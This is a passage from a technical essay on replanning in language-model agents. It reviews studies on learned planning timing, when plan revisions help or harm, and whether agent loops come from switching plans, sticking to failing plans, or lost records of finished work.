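After both training stages, the agent that could plan scored 0.387, slightly more than the best untrained 70B agent, and used 85 per cent fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, allowing the agent to plan made it worse. It wrote about six times as much as the fully trained agent and scored little more than half as high. Reinforcement learning seems to improve planning habits that a model already has, but it didn't create good ones here.

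People could also steer the fully trained agent by writing its plans. No agent had collected a diamond alone, but with their help this one did after about 20 attempts. An agent that planned only implicitly would be harder to steer this way.

The learned planning habits were fragile. Early on, the researchers penalized frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions, but they dropped the penalties because the agents often stopped planning entirely. In another test, when they loosened the constraint that keeps a model close to its starting point during training, the agent tended to plan once at the start of the game and never again.

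### Did the timing make the difference?

The comparison in the table shows that a trained agent does better when it can plan, but it doesn't show that the agent chose good moments to plan. Testing that would require a third version with the same training that planned on a fixed schedule, such as every four steps, and Paglieri and colleagues didn't report one. The advantage might come from having plans at all, or from the imitation stage, where the plans explained the actions the model was learning to copy.

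One of their own results adds to the doubt. When they later penalized agents for each token of planning, the agents planned less often and wrote shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the agents had absorbed the planning into their ordinary choice of actions. If so, the written plans and their timing mattered less by the end of training.

They also had GPT-5 mini judge how the plans ended. The fully trained agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. After imitation alone, the figures were 16 and 35 per cent. The agent's timing had improved, but about two in five of its plans were still neither completed within 15 steps nor replaced for a good reason. Some of those may have needed more than 15 steps.

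Labiosa and Hanna provide a better test of timing in *When to Plan* (2026), although not with language models. They trained a small controller to choose between a fast policy that reacts without planning and a slower planner that makes short, medium or long plans. The agent carries out each plan in full before the controller chooses again. Labiosa and Hanna compared this agent with agents that only reacted and agents that always made plans of one length, in effect replanning at a fixed interval. The table gives the average time each took to plan and act.

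| Task | Learned timing | Best fixed policy | Never plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 |
| Finding a key and a door | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 |
| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 |

The learned controller was fastest on every task, and roughly twice as fast as any fixed policy on two of them. It relied on two signals in particular. One was how much four copies of the fast policy disagreed about what to do, a sign that the situation was unfamiliar. The other was a short history of recent observations and choices, which helped it detect when the agent had stopped making progress. The average time across the five tasks rose from 24.1 to 43.5 without the history, and to 36.8 without the disagreement signal.

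Labiosa and Hanna gave their planner a perfect model of the world, so replanning took time but seldom produced a bad plan. Their experiment therefore leaves out most of the instability that Paglieri and colleagues worry about. They also set up the tasks so that the fast policy had been trained on only about half of them, so the controller could gain a lot by telling familiar situations from unfamiliar ones.

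### Newer work on language models

Two studies from 2026 look at when an agent should reason before acting, which is a broader question than when it should replan. *AdaptR1* supports the claim that prompting is not enough. Before training, a model that could skip its reasoning did so 13 per cent of the time on one set of multi-step questions. After reinforcement learning, with the same prompt, it did so 51 per cent of the time. But its accuracy also rose from 8 to 53 out of 100, so the model learned much more than when to reason.

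*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) comes close to measuring the value of reasoning at a given turn. Its method, RACE, removes the reasoning from one turn and measures how much this lowers the model's likelihood of taking the correct actions that follow. If the likelihood hardly falls, the reasoning from earlier turns was enough. Models trained with this signal reasoned much less on four sets of agent tasks and performed as well as before or better. The method needs examples of correct actions, which are easier to collect for a game or a quiz than for open-ended tasks in a web shop.

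All the models in Paglieri and colleagues' planning experiments date from 2025 or earlier. The closest replication on newer models is Otani and colleagues' comparison of step-by-step planning with full plans revised only after a failure. On one set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 84.5 per cent with full plans and 69.1 per cent with step-by-step planning. The difference arose largely because the model tended to repeat failed calls when planning step by step. When the researchers made a search tool less reliable, its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points with step-by-step planning and by 6.5 with full plans.

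The pattern didn't hold for every model. On questions about Wikipedia articles, Qwen3 did better step by step, scoring 61.5 per cent compared with 51.7. Otani and colleagues didn't test planning at intermediate intervals, so their results are evidence against planning at every step but don't confirm that an intermediate frequency is best.

Their full-plan agent also needed no training in when to replan. Simple triggers can be more selective than waiting for a failure. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), agents that replanned only when a partner surprised them made far fewer new plans than agents that replanned every ten steps, and earned similar rewards. Learned timing is worth the training only if it outperforms rules like these, but experiments on language models have mostly compared it with always planning or never planning.

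A trained agent may also learn timing that suits only its training tasks. Labiosa and Hanna tried to guard against this by hiding the details of each task from their controller, so that it had to rely on general signs such as disagreement and lack of progress. Those signs would not reveal every stale plan, because an agent can be confident and make steady progress while speeding up a query nobody uses. If the goals in its training tasks never changed, checking whether a goal still mattered would have used tokens without increasing its reward, so it would have learned not to check.

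## Whether the harm comes from frequent replanning or from poor revisions

Training an agent to time its replanning is worthwhile only if badly timed replanning does harm. If frequent replanning is itself harmful, scaffolds will need to limit it however good their models become. If the harm comes from bad new plans, better planners and checkers should remove the problem, and a limit would also block useful revisions. Paglieri and colleagues' results on planning frequency can't show which explanation is right, because an agent that planned more often also had more chances to write a bad plan.

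### When a revision lowers the odds

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that writes a plan, has a checker judge it and has a reviser rewrite it. The checker and the reviser are usually language models, and both make mistakes. A plan is valid if it would complete the task.

Let a be the chance that a revision fixes an invalid plan, and b the chance that it breaks a valid one. If a share Q of plans is valid and the agent revises them all, the share afterwards is

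Q′ = Q(1 − b) + (1 − Q)a.

Revision lowers the share whenever Q is above a/(a + b).

Suppose the reviser has a 0.3 chance of fixing a bad plan (a) and a 0.1 chance of breaking a good one (b), so the break-even point is 0.75. Out of 100 plans, 90 are valid. On average, the first round of revision breaks 9 of those and fixes 3 of the other 10, which leaves 84 valid plans. The second round breaks 8.4 and fixes 4.8, which leaves 80.4. Further rounds would bring the number closer to 75. If only 50 plans had been valid at the start, the same reviser would have raised the number to 60 and then 66. The reviser is three times as likely to fix a bad plan as to break a good one, but it still harms the first pool because that pool starts with nine good plans for every bad one.

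In this model, the share of valid plans in the pool approaches a level set by the quality of the revisions, and the number of revisions determines how close it gets. If b were zero, extra revisions could never lower that share.

Replanning from scratch is a special case. Suppose a fresh plan is valid 80 per cent of the time, whatever the old plan was like. Then a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and the break-even point is 0.8. If 90 per cent of the plans are valid at first, one round of replanning lowers that to 80 per cent. Fifty more rounds waste computation but leave the share of valid plans at 80 per cent.

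### Revising only the doubtful plans

An agent can use its checker to choose which plans to revise. Suppose 90 out of 100 plans are valid, and the checker rejects 10 per cent of valid plans and 80 per cent of invalid ones. Suppose also that revision breaks 10 per cent of valid plans and fixes 30 per cent of invalid ones. If the agent revises only the rejected plans, it revises 9 valid plans and breaks 0.9 on average, and it revises 8 invalid plans and fixes 2.4. That leaves an average of 91.5 valid plans, compared with 84 if the agent revised all 100.

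Wu and colleagues' stopping rule applies this idea to a single plan. The agent estimates the chance p that its plan is valid, updates p after each check, and revises only while p is below a/(a + b). Suppose p starts at 90 per cent, and a weaker checker rejects 20 per cent of valid plans and 60 per cent of invalid ones. One rejection lowers p to 75 per cent, the break-even point, so a revision would not raise the chance of a valid plan. A second rejection lowers p to 50 per cent, and a revision would now raise that chance by 10 percentage points. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent, which may not hold when the same model checks the same plan twice.

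### How acceptance can rise while plans get worse

The checker's reports may not show that revision is doing harm. Suppose the checker accepts 90 per cent of valid plans and 40 per cent of invalid ones. If revision lowers the share of valid plans from 90 to 80.4 per cent, the acceptance rate falls from 85 to about 80 per cent, so the decline is visible. But if later revisions remove what the checker flags without fixing the plans, the checker might start accepting 80 per cent of the invalid ones. The acceptance rate would then rise from 85 to 88 per cent, even though fewer plans were valid.

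A scaffold that keeps revising until a checker accepts the plan also gives the checker more chances to accept an invalid one. If the checker has a 40 per cent chance of accepting an invalid plan at each check, the plan will pass at least one of five checks 92 per cent of the time, even if none of the revisions fixes it.

In an example Wu and colleagues give from an arithmetic test, the agent had to calculate a bill for 150 minutes, charged in ten-minute intervals. Its first answer, 75 dollars, was correct but passed only four of eight checks. The researchers had given the reviser an altered problem with 17-minute intervals, so it changed the answer to 40 dollars, which passed six of the eight checks.

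### The same number of revisions, opposite results

That example comes from a stress setting in which the reviser always worked from an altered problem. The test used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 500 arithmetic problems.

| Policy | Correct final answers | Average number of revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise | 70.0% | 0 |
| Always revise once | 24.6% | 1 |
| Always revise five times | 11.6% | 5 |
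| Revise until most checks accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Wu and colleagues' stopping rule | 72.2% | 0.72 |

Most of the stopping rule's benefit came from leaving answers unchanged. It did 60.6 percentage points better than five fixed rounds of revision but only 2.2 points better than never revising, and the 2.2-point difference could be chance.

When the same model revised its answers using the correct problem, five rounds raised its accuracy from 74.0 to 87.5 per cent. The first round fixed 42 per cent of wrong answers and broke 2 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy as long as it starts below about 95 per cent. The stopping rule reached only 84.5 per cent because it sometimes stopped too early. The stress setting differed mainly in using altered problems, though it also sampled revisions more randomly. Five rounds helped with the correct problem but did severe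 harm in the stress setting, which is strong evidence that the quality of revisions determines whether they help.

The number of revisions still matters, partly because their quality changes from round to round. With the correct problem, the chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from 41.5 per cent in the first round to 3.2 per cent in the fifth, probably because the model fixed the easy mistakes first. In the stress setting, the first-round rates imply that accuracy should settle at about 29 per cent, but it fell to 12.2 per cent after three rounds. An agent that measures a and b on first revisions can therefore overestimate accuracy after later ones.

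Repeated revision lowered accuracy in six of the eight settings that Wu and colleagues tested. At least four of those six used altered problems, so the result is weak evidence of how often revision does harm in ordinary use.

On the arithmetic problems, a much stronger checker prevented most of the damage, but only when its verdicts could stop the revisions. Five fixed rounds of revision, carried out whatever the checker reported, still cut accuracy from 72.7 to 9.7 per cent. With a stopping rule that used the checker's verdicts and the true error rates, accuracy was 66.3 per cent, which was still worse than never revising.

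### Requiring a clear win

The stopping rule needs good estimates of how often the checker and the reviser make mistakes. In a stress test with Llama 3 8B, the checker accepted 39 per cent of valid answers and 36 per cent of invalid ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Because the estimates of the checker's error rates were wrong, the rule let revision continue, and accuracy fell to 22.3 per cent, compared with 80.3 per cent without revision.

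Wu and colleagues' fallback avoids these estimates by keeping the current plan unless a new one wins at least five more of the eight votes. With Llama, it scored 79.3 per cent. Across seven settings, it scored at most about 2 points below making no revisions. It gained less where revision worked well, reaching 81.0 per cent with the correct arithmetic problems, compared with 87.5 for five fixed rounds.

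The margin is so strict that no rival can replace a plan once it has won four votes, because the rival would need nine votes and there are only eight. The researchers chose the margin after trying every value from zero to eight on the same seven settings, so it may work less well elsewhere.

This is a switching margin like Howard's, but measured in votes instead of route cost. It saves no computation, because the agent still has to write and check the revisions it rejects.

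### When models reconsider correct answers

Altered problems make revision look unusually bad. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models answer unaltered questions and then reconsider their answers without new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task.

Wu and colleagues' formula gives the break-even points for four of Zhang's results.

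| Model and task | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Break-even point | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 35.0% | 5.4% | 86.5% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 20.7% | 1.4% | 93.6% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 35.0% | 19.1% | 64.7% | 17.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92.0% | 79.5% | 86.1% |

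The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed a much larger share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it had few correct answers to begin with, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger one started above its break-even accuracy, the level at which corrections and new errors cancel out, and lost 1.1 points.

Revision may therefore be less useful for better planners, because it can break more valid plans and the remaining mistakes may be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model. If 95 per cent of a model's plans are valid and revision fixes 20 per cent of the rest, revision increases the number of valid plans only if it breaks less than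 about 1 per cent of those that were already valid.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Zhang compared five instructions across 11 models on the reading questions, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check did the least harm. Instructions that pushed for a different answer led models to change more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. A scaffold that keeps asking for a better plan could cause some of the instability that its designers blame on the model.

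Zhang also tried predicting, from the first answer, whether a revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8 per cent without revision, 72.3 per cent with revision every time, and 86.0 per cent with revision only when the predictor predicted it would help. But for Qwen3-Coder on questions about cause and effect, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, and using the predictor eliminated the entire gain because the answers were left unrevised. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't always show that the predictor's training and test questions were separate.

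*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) uses the same mathematics to argue that even weak revisions can lead to good solutions if the model makes enough of them. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5 per cent of the time at first, and each revision has a 2 per cent chance of fixing a wrong solution and a 1 per cent chance of breaking a correct one. After 100 revisions, the solution is correct about 64 per cent of the time. This approach suits problems where only the final answer counts, but an agent that acts between revisions would spend much of that time carrying out bad plans.

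### Frequent replanning without much harm

*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* tested agents that did act between revisions. A GPT-4o agent played a cooking game with a trained partner, and each version of the agent had a different trigger for interrupting its current job, such as chopping meat, and choosing another. One version replanned when the partner's behaviour contradicted the agent's estimate of what the partner was doing. Others replanned every ten steps, whenever the partner finished a job or held a relevant item, or when a second language model recommended it.

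The table gives the average reward in four of the nine settings, with the number of replans per game in brackets. Each setting combines a kitchen layout with partners who prefer certain jobs.

| Setting | Partner's surprises | Every 10 steps | Partner's jobs and items | Second model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open kitchen, plating and washing | 1,533 (2.0) | 1,490 (43) | 1,510 (169) | 1,480 (119) |
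| Open kitchen, chopping and cooking | 337 (1.8) | 515 (15) | 304 (50) | 403 (34) |
| Ring kitchen, plating and washing | 663 (1.6) | 695 (67) | 629 (107) | 721 (97) |
| Ring kitchen, fetching ingredients | 506 (9.3) | 416 (53) | 455 (111) | 558 (103) |

Frequent replanning took much more computation but did not consistently lower the reward. However, results varied widely between games. In the first setting, the standard deviation for the agent that replanned after surprises was 410 points, so a real loss of a hundred points or more might not show in the averages.

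The counts also seem to leave out the choice of a new job when the previous one ends. Each game lasted 2,400 steps and no job could last more than 30, so every agent must have chosen a job at least 80 times. The agents therefore differed less in how often they planned than the table suggests.

The game setup also limited the damage a bad revision could do. The agent chose from 27 ready-made jobs, and the scaffold removed any that were currently impossible. The researchers used the model's least random sampling setting, which should reduce arbitrary changes of plan. A mistaken switch could waste at most 30 steps of work on the current job, while a coding agent that drops a half-built cache may lose hours of work.

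Zhang and colleagues' block-pushing experiment separately varied how often the agent replanned and how good its planning was. The planner predicted the effects of each push with either a learned physics model or the simulator itself, whose predictions were exact. The table gives the number of tasks completed out of 64.

| Replanning interval | Learned predictions | Exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
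| Every step | 33.7 | 60 |
| Every 2 steps | 29.4 | 51 |
| Every 3 steps | 21.4 | 43 |
| Every 4 steps | 16.8 | 42 |
| Every 6 steps | 12.9 | 24 |

More frequent replanning helped with both learned and exact predictions, and exact predictions helped at every frequency. When the researchers made the block slide further without retraining the learned model, the planner that used it completed only 4 to 23 tasks, even though it replanned at every step. With exact predictions, the planner completed 44 to 56, so frequent replanning did not make up for bad predictions.

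When computation is limited, frequent replanning can lower the quality of plans because the agent has less computation for each one. On a tight budget, a planner that compared 8 options at every step completed 12.5 tasks, and one that compared 32 options every four steps completed 16.8, though the difference could be due to chance.

*When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* points out that even an accurate planner can destabilise an agent if calls to the planner are slow. Better plans would not solve that unless they were also faster to produce.

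### A revision based on new evidence

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* tested agents on 104 tasks on live sites and compared the agents' plans with plans based on experts' annotations. The agents replanned only once, after exploring a website and failing to complete a subgoal.

Replanning made the plans less like the human ones. For GPT-5-nano, the share of human steps with an exact match in the agent's plan fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent when the agent wrote its plans in ordinary English, and from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent when it used a formal planning language. But the agent completed more subgoals and whole tasks with the new plans.

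Similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of a revision's quality, because the human plan may be only one of several good routes, and an agent that has explored the site may know which ones it can follow. Part of the decline may also come from the measurement. The prompt told an agent that kept its old plan to list only the remaining steps, so the comparison could count finished steps as missing. In the formal plans, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent.

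The gain in completed tasks is weaker evidence that the new plans were better, because replanning also gave the agent another attempt. A fairer comparison would have let some agents retry the old plan. A language model also judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal, and its judgements matched the researchers' in 41 of 50 cases. Planning was also not the main obstacle, since GPT-5-nano succeeded only 36.4 per cent of the time even with human plans.

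Still, the contrast with Zhang's self-correction tests is plausible. A model that reconsiders an answer without new evidence has little to guide it, while an agent that has just found a menu missing has a specific reason to change its plan. The agent's revision should therefore be more likely to fix a bad plan and less likely to break a good one.

### Why good revisions may not be enough

Together, these experiments count against both simple explanations. Agents in the cooking game and the block-pushing test replanned often without clear harm, so frequent replanning alone isn't always harmful. In Wu and colleagues' stress setting, one bad revision per problem ruined most of the results, so a limit on how often agents replan would have to be extremely strict to help.

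But better planners and checkers might not stop an agent from switching between good plans without finishing any of them. In the checkout example, building a cache and rewriting the query would both work. An agent that keeps switching between them never writes an invalid plan, so b is zero and a perfect checker would approve every switch, but the agent could still fail to finish either one. The coin-tossing agent described earlier had the same problem, though both its goals were good.

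Wu and colleagues' model leaves out this loss because it tracks only whether a plan is valid. To prevent the loss, a checker would have to compare the new plan with finishing the old one, counting the work already done. If that comparison were accurate, Sutton and colleagues' theorem would apply and the agent would need no limit. An agent whose checker only decides whether a plan would work still needs a switching margin.

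None of these experiments measured how much work language-model agents lose by switching between valid plans. For now, it makes more sense to restrict plan changes made without new evidence than to restrict all plan reviews.

Designers can also measure a and b for their own agents by testing a sample of plans before and after revision, though a small sample gives only rough estimates. If revision fixes 30 out of 100 invalid plans and breaks 10 out of 100 valid ones, the margins of error are about 9 and 6 percentage points, so the break-even point could be anywhere from 57 to 91 per cent. Designers could use these estimates to identify a very poor reviser, but not to set a precise threshold.

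### An experiment to separate frequency from quality

A better experiment would control both how often the agent receives a new plan and what that plan contains. The tasks could be software problems, each with two known solutions and automatic tests for success. The agent would receive a new plan at every step, every 4 steps, every 16 steps, or only after a failure. At each frequency, researchers would compare four kinds of new plan.

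| New plan | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| The old plan in different words | Harm from the interruption itself |
| Either valid plan, chosen at random | Work lost by switching |
| The old plan, with a 5% chance of an added fault | Harm from bad revisions |
| A plan the model writes itself | The combined effect in ordinary use |

If success fell as replanning became more frequent in the first condition, better planning would not help, because the plan never changed. If success fell only in the second, that would suggest the harm came from lost work, which a switching margin or a better record of progress could reduce. If frequency did no harm in either condition, but success fell when the model wrote its own plans, poor revisions would be the likely cause.

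The third condition would show how well the agent copes with bad revisions. If the faults stayed in the plan, 44 per cent of plans would still be sound after 16 revisions (0.95¹⁶), so any higher success rate would mean the agent had noticed some faults or worked around them.

All the agents should have the same limit on actions, and the researchers should report computation separately. They could also use two controls from Zhang and colleagues to separate the effect of the number of replans from the effect of their timing. One control replans at random times but at the same overall rate, and the other follows a schedule recorded on a different task. In the block-pushing test, none of the four rules for timing replans clearly led to more completed tasks than the schedules recorded on a different task. A second set of tasks, with requirements that change partway through, would let the researchers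 weigh the benefits of replanning against the harm.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 70 to 60 per cent, the experiment would need about 350 runs for each combination of frequency and plan, or roughly 5,600 runs for all 16 combinations. Fewer might be enough if every combination used the same tasks.

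## Whether loops and repeated work show too much replanning or too little

Few designers will run thousands of trials to find out why an agent fails. Most will work from the log of a failed run, which often shows the agent repeating the same actions. This repetition alone doesn't show whether the agent replans too much or too little. An agent can loop because it can't stick to a plan, because it never gives up on a plan that keeps failing, or because it loses track of what it has already done.

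The cause matters because a remedy for one fault can make another worse. A switching margin helps an agent that changes plans too often, but it would keep a stuck agent on its failing plan even longer and do little for a forgetful one.

### Three causes of a loop

The table gives a constructed trace of each fault in the checkout example.

| Step | Changes plans too often | Keeps a failing plan | Forgets finished work |
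|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to build a cache and creates the file | Plans to install a caching library, but the installer can't find it | Plans to measure the page and then build a cache; measures 4.1 seconds |
| 2 | Plans to rewrite the query and opens it | Same plan, same command, same error | Reads several long files; the scaffold's summary of the history omits the measurement |
| 3 | Plans to build a cache and opens the file | Same plan, same command, same error | Same plan; measures 4.1 seconds |
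| 4 | Plans to rewrite the query and opens it | Same plan, same command, same error | Reads more files; the new summary omits the measurement again |

An agent that replans too often changes its stored plan before each repeated step, even though no test result or message justifies the change. A stuck agent keeps the same plan and repeats a step that keeps failing, even though the error is in its prompt. A forgetful agent also keeps its plan, but it repeats a step that worked the first time and whose result is no longer in the prompt.

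To check for forgetting, a designer needs the exact text that the model received before each action. The full log isn't enough, because it includes everything the scaffold later cut.

The causes can also combine. An agent may switch plans because a summary left out its half-built cache. The log then shows a change of plan without new evidence, but the agent would probably have kept building the cache if the summary had mentioned it.

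Some endless loops come from an agent's code rather than the model's decisions. Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for paths that could repeat costly operations without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 paths, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

### When repetition is harmless

Howard's detectors would flag several of these patterns, but repetition isn't always a fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59 per cent of its failed ones. Agents often have good reasons to repeat steps when they explore a problem.

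*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a loop only when an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. Rerunning the tests after an edit therefore doesn't count if the results have changed. The definition still counts some sensible behaviour as a loop, such as checking a build twice while it is still running.

Across six models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop of this kind failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. But difficult tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. Suppose an agent loops on 20 per cent of easy tasks and 70 per cent of hard ones, and fails 10 per cent of easy tasks and 60 per cent of hard ones whether it loops or not. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, 49 per cent of the looping runs would fail, compared with 24 per cent of the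 others, even though the loops caused none of the failures.

### Three studies from 2025

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known count of repeated steps. The researchers collected 1,642 logs from seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. Human experts studied 150 logs to develop a list of failure types (MAST), and a language model then applied it to the full set. The experts' labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

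In one study, step repetition made up 15.7 per cent of the labelled failures. One run can have several failures, so the share of runs with repeated steps may be different. Repetition tended to occur in the same runs as a failure to recognise when to stop, with a correlation of 0.55, so some agents may have repeated steps because they didn't realise the task was finished. The study didn't test this, and its label covers repeated steps whatever their cause.

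*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that reason at length instead of acting. In one pattern it describes, "analysis paralysis", an agent keeps planning future steps but makes little progress. For example, an agent told that line 10 has an indentation error might debate rewriting the whole class instead of fixing the line.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 3,908 runs in which 19 models tried to fix real software problems. It scored each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking without knowing whether the fix had worked, and its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs. Models trained to reason averaged 3.5, and other models averaged 2.2. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 points lower among the others.

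These are correlations, and a weak model may both overthink and fail. Cuadron and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 twice on each problem at low reasoning effort and kept the run with the lower overthinking score. This gave a success rate of 27.3 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for a single run. The score therefore helps to pick out successful runs, but this result doesn't show that overthinking caused the other runs to fail.

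The study also provides little evidence about loops. Its score combines analysis paralysis, taking several actions without waiting for results, and stopping too soon. The paper reports no separate rate for any of them. The researchers told the judge to give a 0, the best score, to an agent that tried the same failing fix again and again, because it was at least waiting for feedback. They also told the judge that alternating between two operations was good, so an agent could oscillate for an entire run and still get a 0.

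*Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), comes closest of the three studies to examining excessive replanning. It looks at changes of approach while a model works out a single answer, when no new evidence can arrive from outside. The researchers call the problem "underthinking" because the model drops promising approaches before exploring them properly.

The 2025 paper "Thoughts Are All Over the Place" tested early reasoning models, including QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. A second model divided each answer wherever the approach changed, often at a word such as "alternatively". On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones. Two more models then judged whether each abandoned approach could have led to the right answer,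 and they found at least one that could have in over 70 per cent of wrong answers.

That figure is probably too high. In a check on 90 examples, the judges wrongly approved 18.2 per cent of the incorrect approaches. If an answer contains six incorrect approaches and the judges' mistakes are independent, they will approve at least one 70 per cent of the time (1 − 0.818⁶). The judges could also see the correct answer, which may have made them too generous.

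The models also changed approach more often on harder problems, so difficulty partly explains the link between switching and wrong answers. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues made QwQ less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach, its accuracy rose on all three sets of questions without further training. This is evidence that some of the switching caused errors. Their penalty on these words works much like a switching margin, though it applies to a model's reasoning rather than to an agent's actions.

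The studies established that repetition and early switching occur, but all of the models they tested are old by late 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current agents do either.

### Missing records and unused ones

Forgetting is the easiest of the three causes to test, because a researcher can delete a record and measure the effect. Chen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They took 300 points where the scaffold had already summarised the history and the agent was about to act. One version of the prompt included the agent's last completed tool call and its result, and the other left them out. The agent repeated that call 3.3 per cent of the time with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. Only the record differed, so removing it caused the extra repeats.

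Routinely summarising an agent's history has a similar effect. On 300 tasks that take long series of tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs when it could see its full history. The rate rose to 57.3 per cent when the scaffold summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 per cent when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

Even with the full record, the agent looped in 29.0 per cent of runs. With summaries, in a quarter of all runs the agent repeated a call that was still in the prompt word for word. Chen and colleagues also tried summaries that listed every call or kept a ledger of attempted actions, and the agent looped in 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of those runs.

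*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that newer models working on data analysis repeated actions both to recheck results still in memory and to recover results that a summary had dropped. Rechecks made up 81 per cent of repeated actions in a group of agents that tended to answer too soon, but only 14 per cent in a group that tended to stop early. Agents in the second group mostly repeated actions to recover dropped results.

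Loops also became more common as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 looped in 22 per cent of runs on tasks of one to three steps and 70 per cent on tasks of eleven or more. The length of a baseline run on the same task predicted fairly well whether an agent would loop, but the agent's habits in that run predicted it no better than chance. In a long task, the agent has more intermediate results to keep track of, and the scaffold has more opportunities to drop one.

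### What temperature reveals

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choices are. If random variation keeps making an agent switch plans, a lower temperature should reduce its loops. If the agent is stuck on one action, a higher temperature should help it try something else.

Most of the evidence suggests that looping agents are stuck rather than replanning too much. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) tested agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. Their loops mostly repeated one action or alternated between two. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the agents retried more at the lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random.

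In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured the entropy of actions taken by agents that work through a command line. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and low when it is nearly certain of one. It started to fall tens to hundreds of turns before a loop began. An agent undecided between two plans should show high entropy, so these agents seem to have looped because they considered too few alternatives.

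The researchers tried two remedies, adjusting the temperature to make the agent's actions more varied and replacing its history with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate | With adaptive temperature | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

In Duan and colleagues' tests, both remedies reduced loops, and summaries did more to preserve accuracy in strong models. Summaries made loops much more common in Chen and colleagues' tests, but the findings are compatible because the summaries were used differently. Chen and colleagues' scaffold summarised whenever the history passed a fixed length, so it often removed useful records. Duan and colleagues used summaries to repair a history that was leading the agent into a loop. A long run of near-identical commands probably encourages a model to write another one, and a summary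 breaks the pattern.

More randomness doesn't produce a better plan. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* reports that in one set of household tasks at a high temperature, a method that reduced retries also lowered the success rate. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) similarly found that a higher temperature reduced loops within a model's reasoning but didn't correct the underlying errors in what the model had learned, so its answers could still be longer than necessary.

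Noise in what an agent observes can have a similar effect. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving its joints. A failed attempt left the puzzle unchanged, so the agent saw the same thing again and often repeated the same moves. Moderate noise in its observations reduced this repetition and raised its success rate.

These results may understate how often agents switch back and forth between plans, because a program that looks for repeated commands can miss an agent that uses different commands when it returns to a plan.

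### Training an agent on its own loops

Since agents often repeat calls they can still see, Chen and colleagues tried changing the model instead of its records. Their method, DeLoop, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts training tasks with a summarised history.
2. A program finds each tool call that repeated an earlier one and got the same result.
3. The program pairs the repeat with the first later action in the same run that was different and didn't loop.
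4. Training makes the model more likely to choose the later action, and less likely to choose the repeat, at the point where it looped.

In one run, the agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it had not marked that server as visited. The training example teaches it to mark the server instead of searching again. The method doesn't require correct answers and can use failed runs.

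| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

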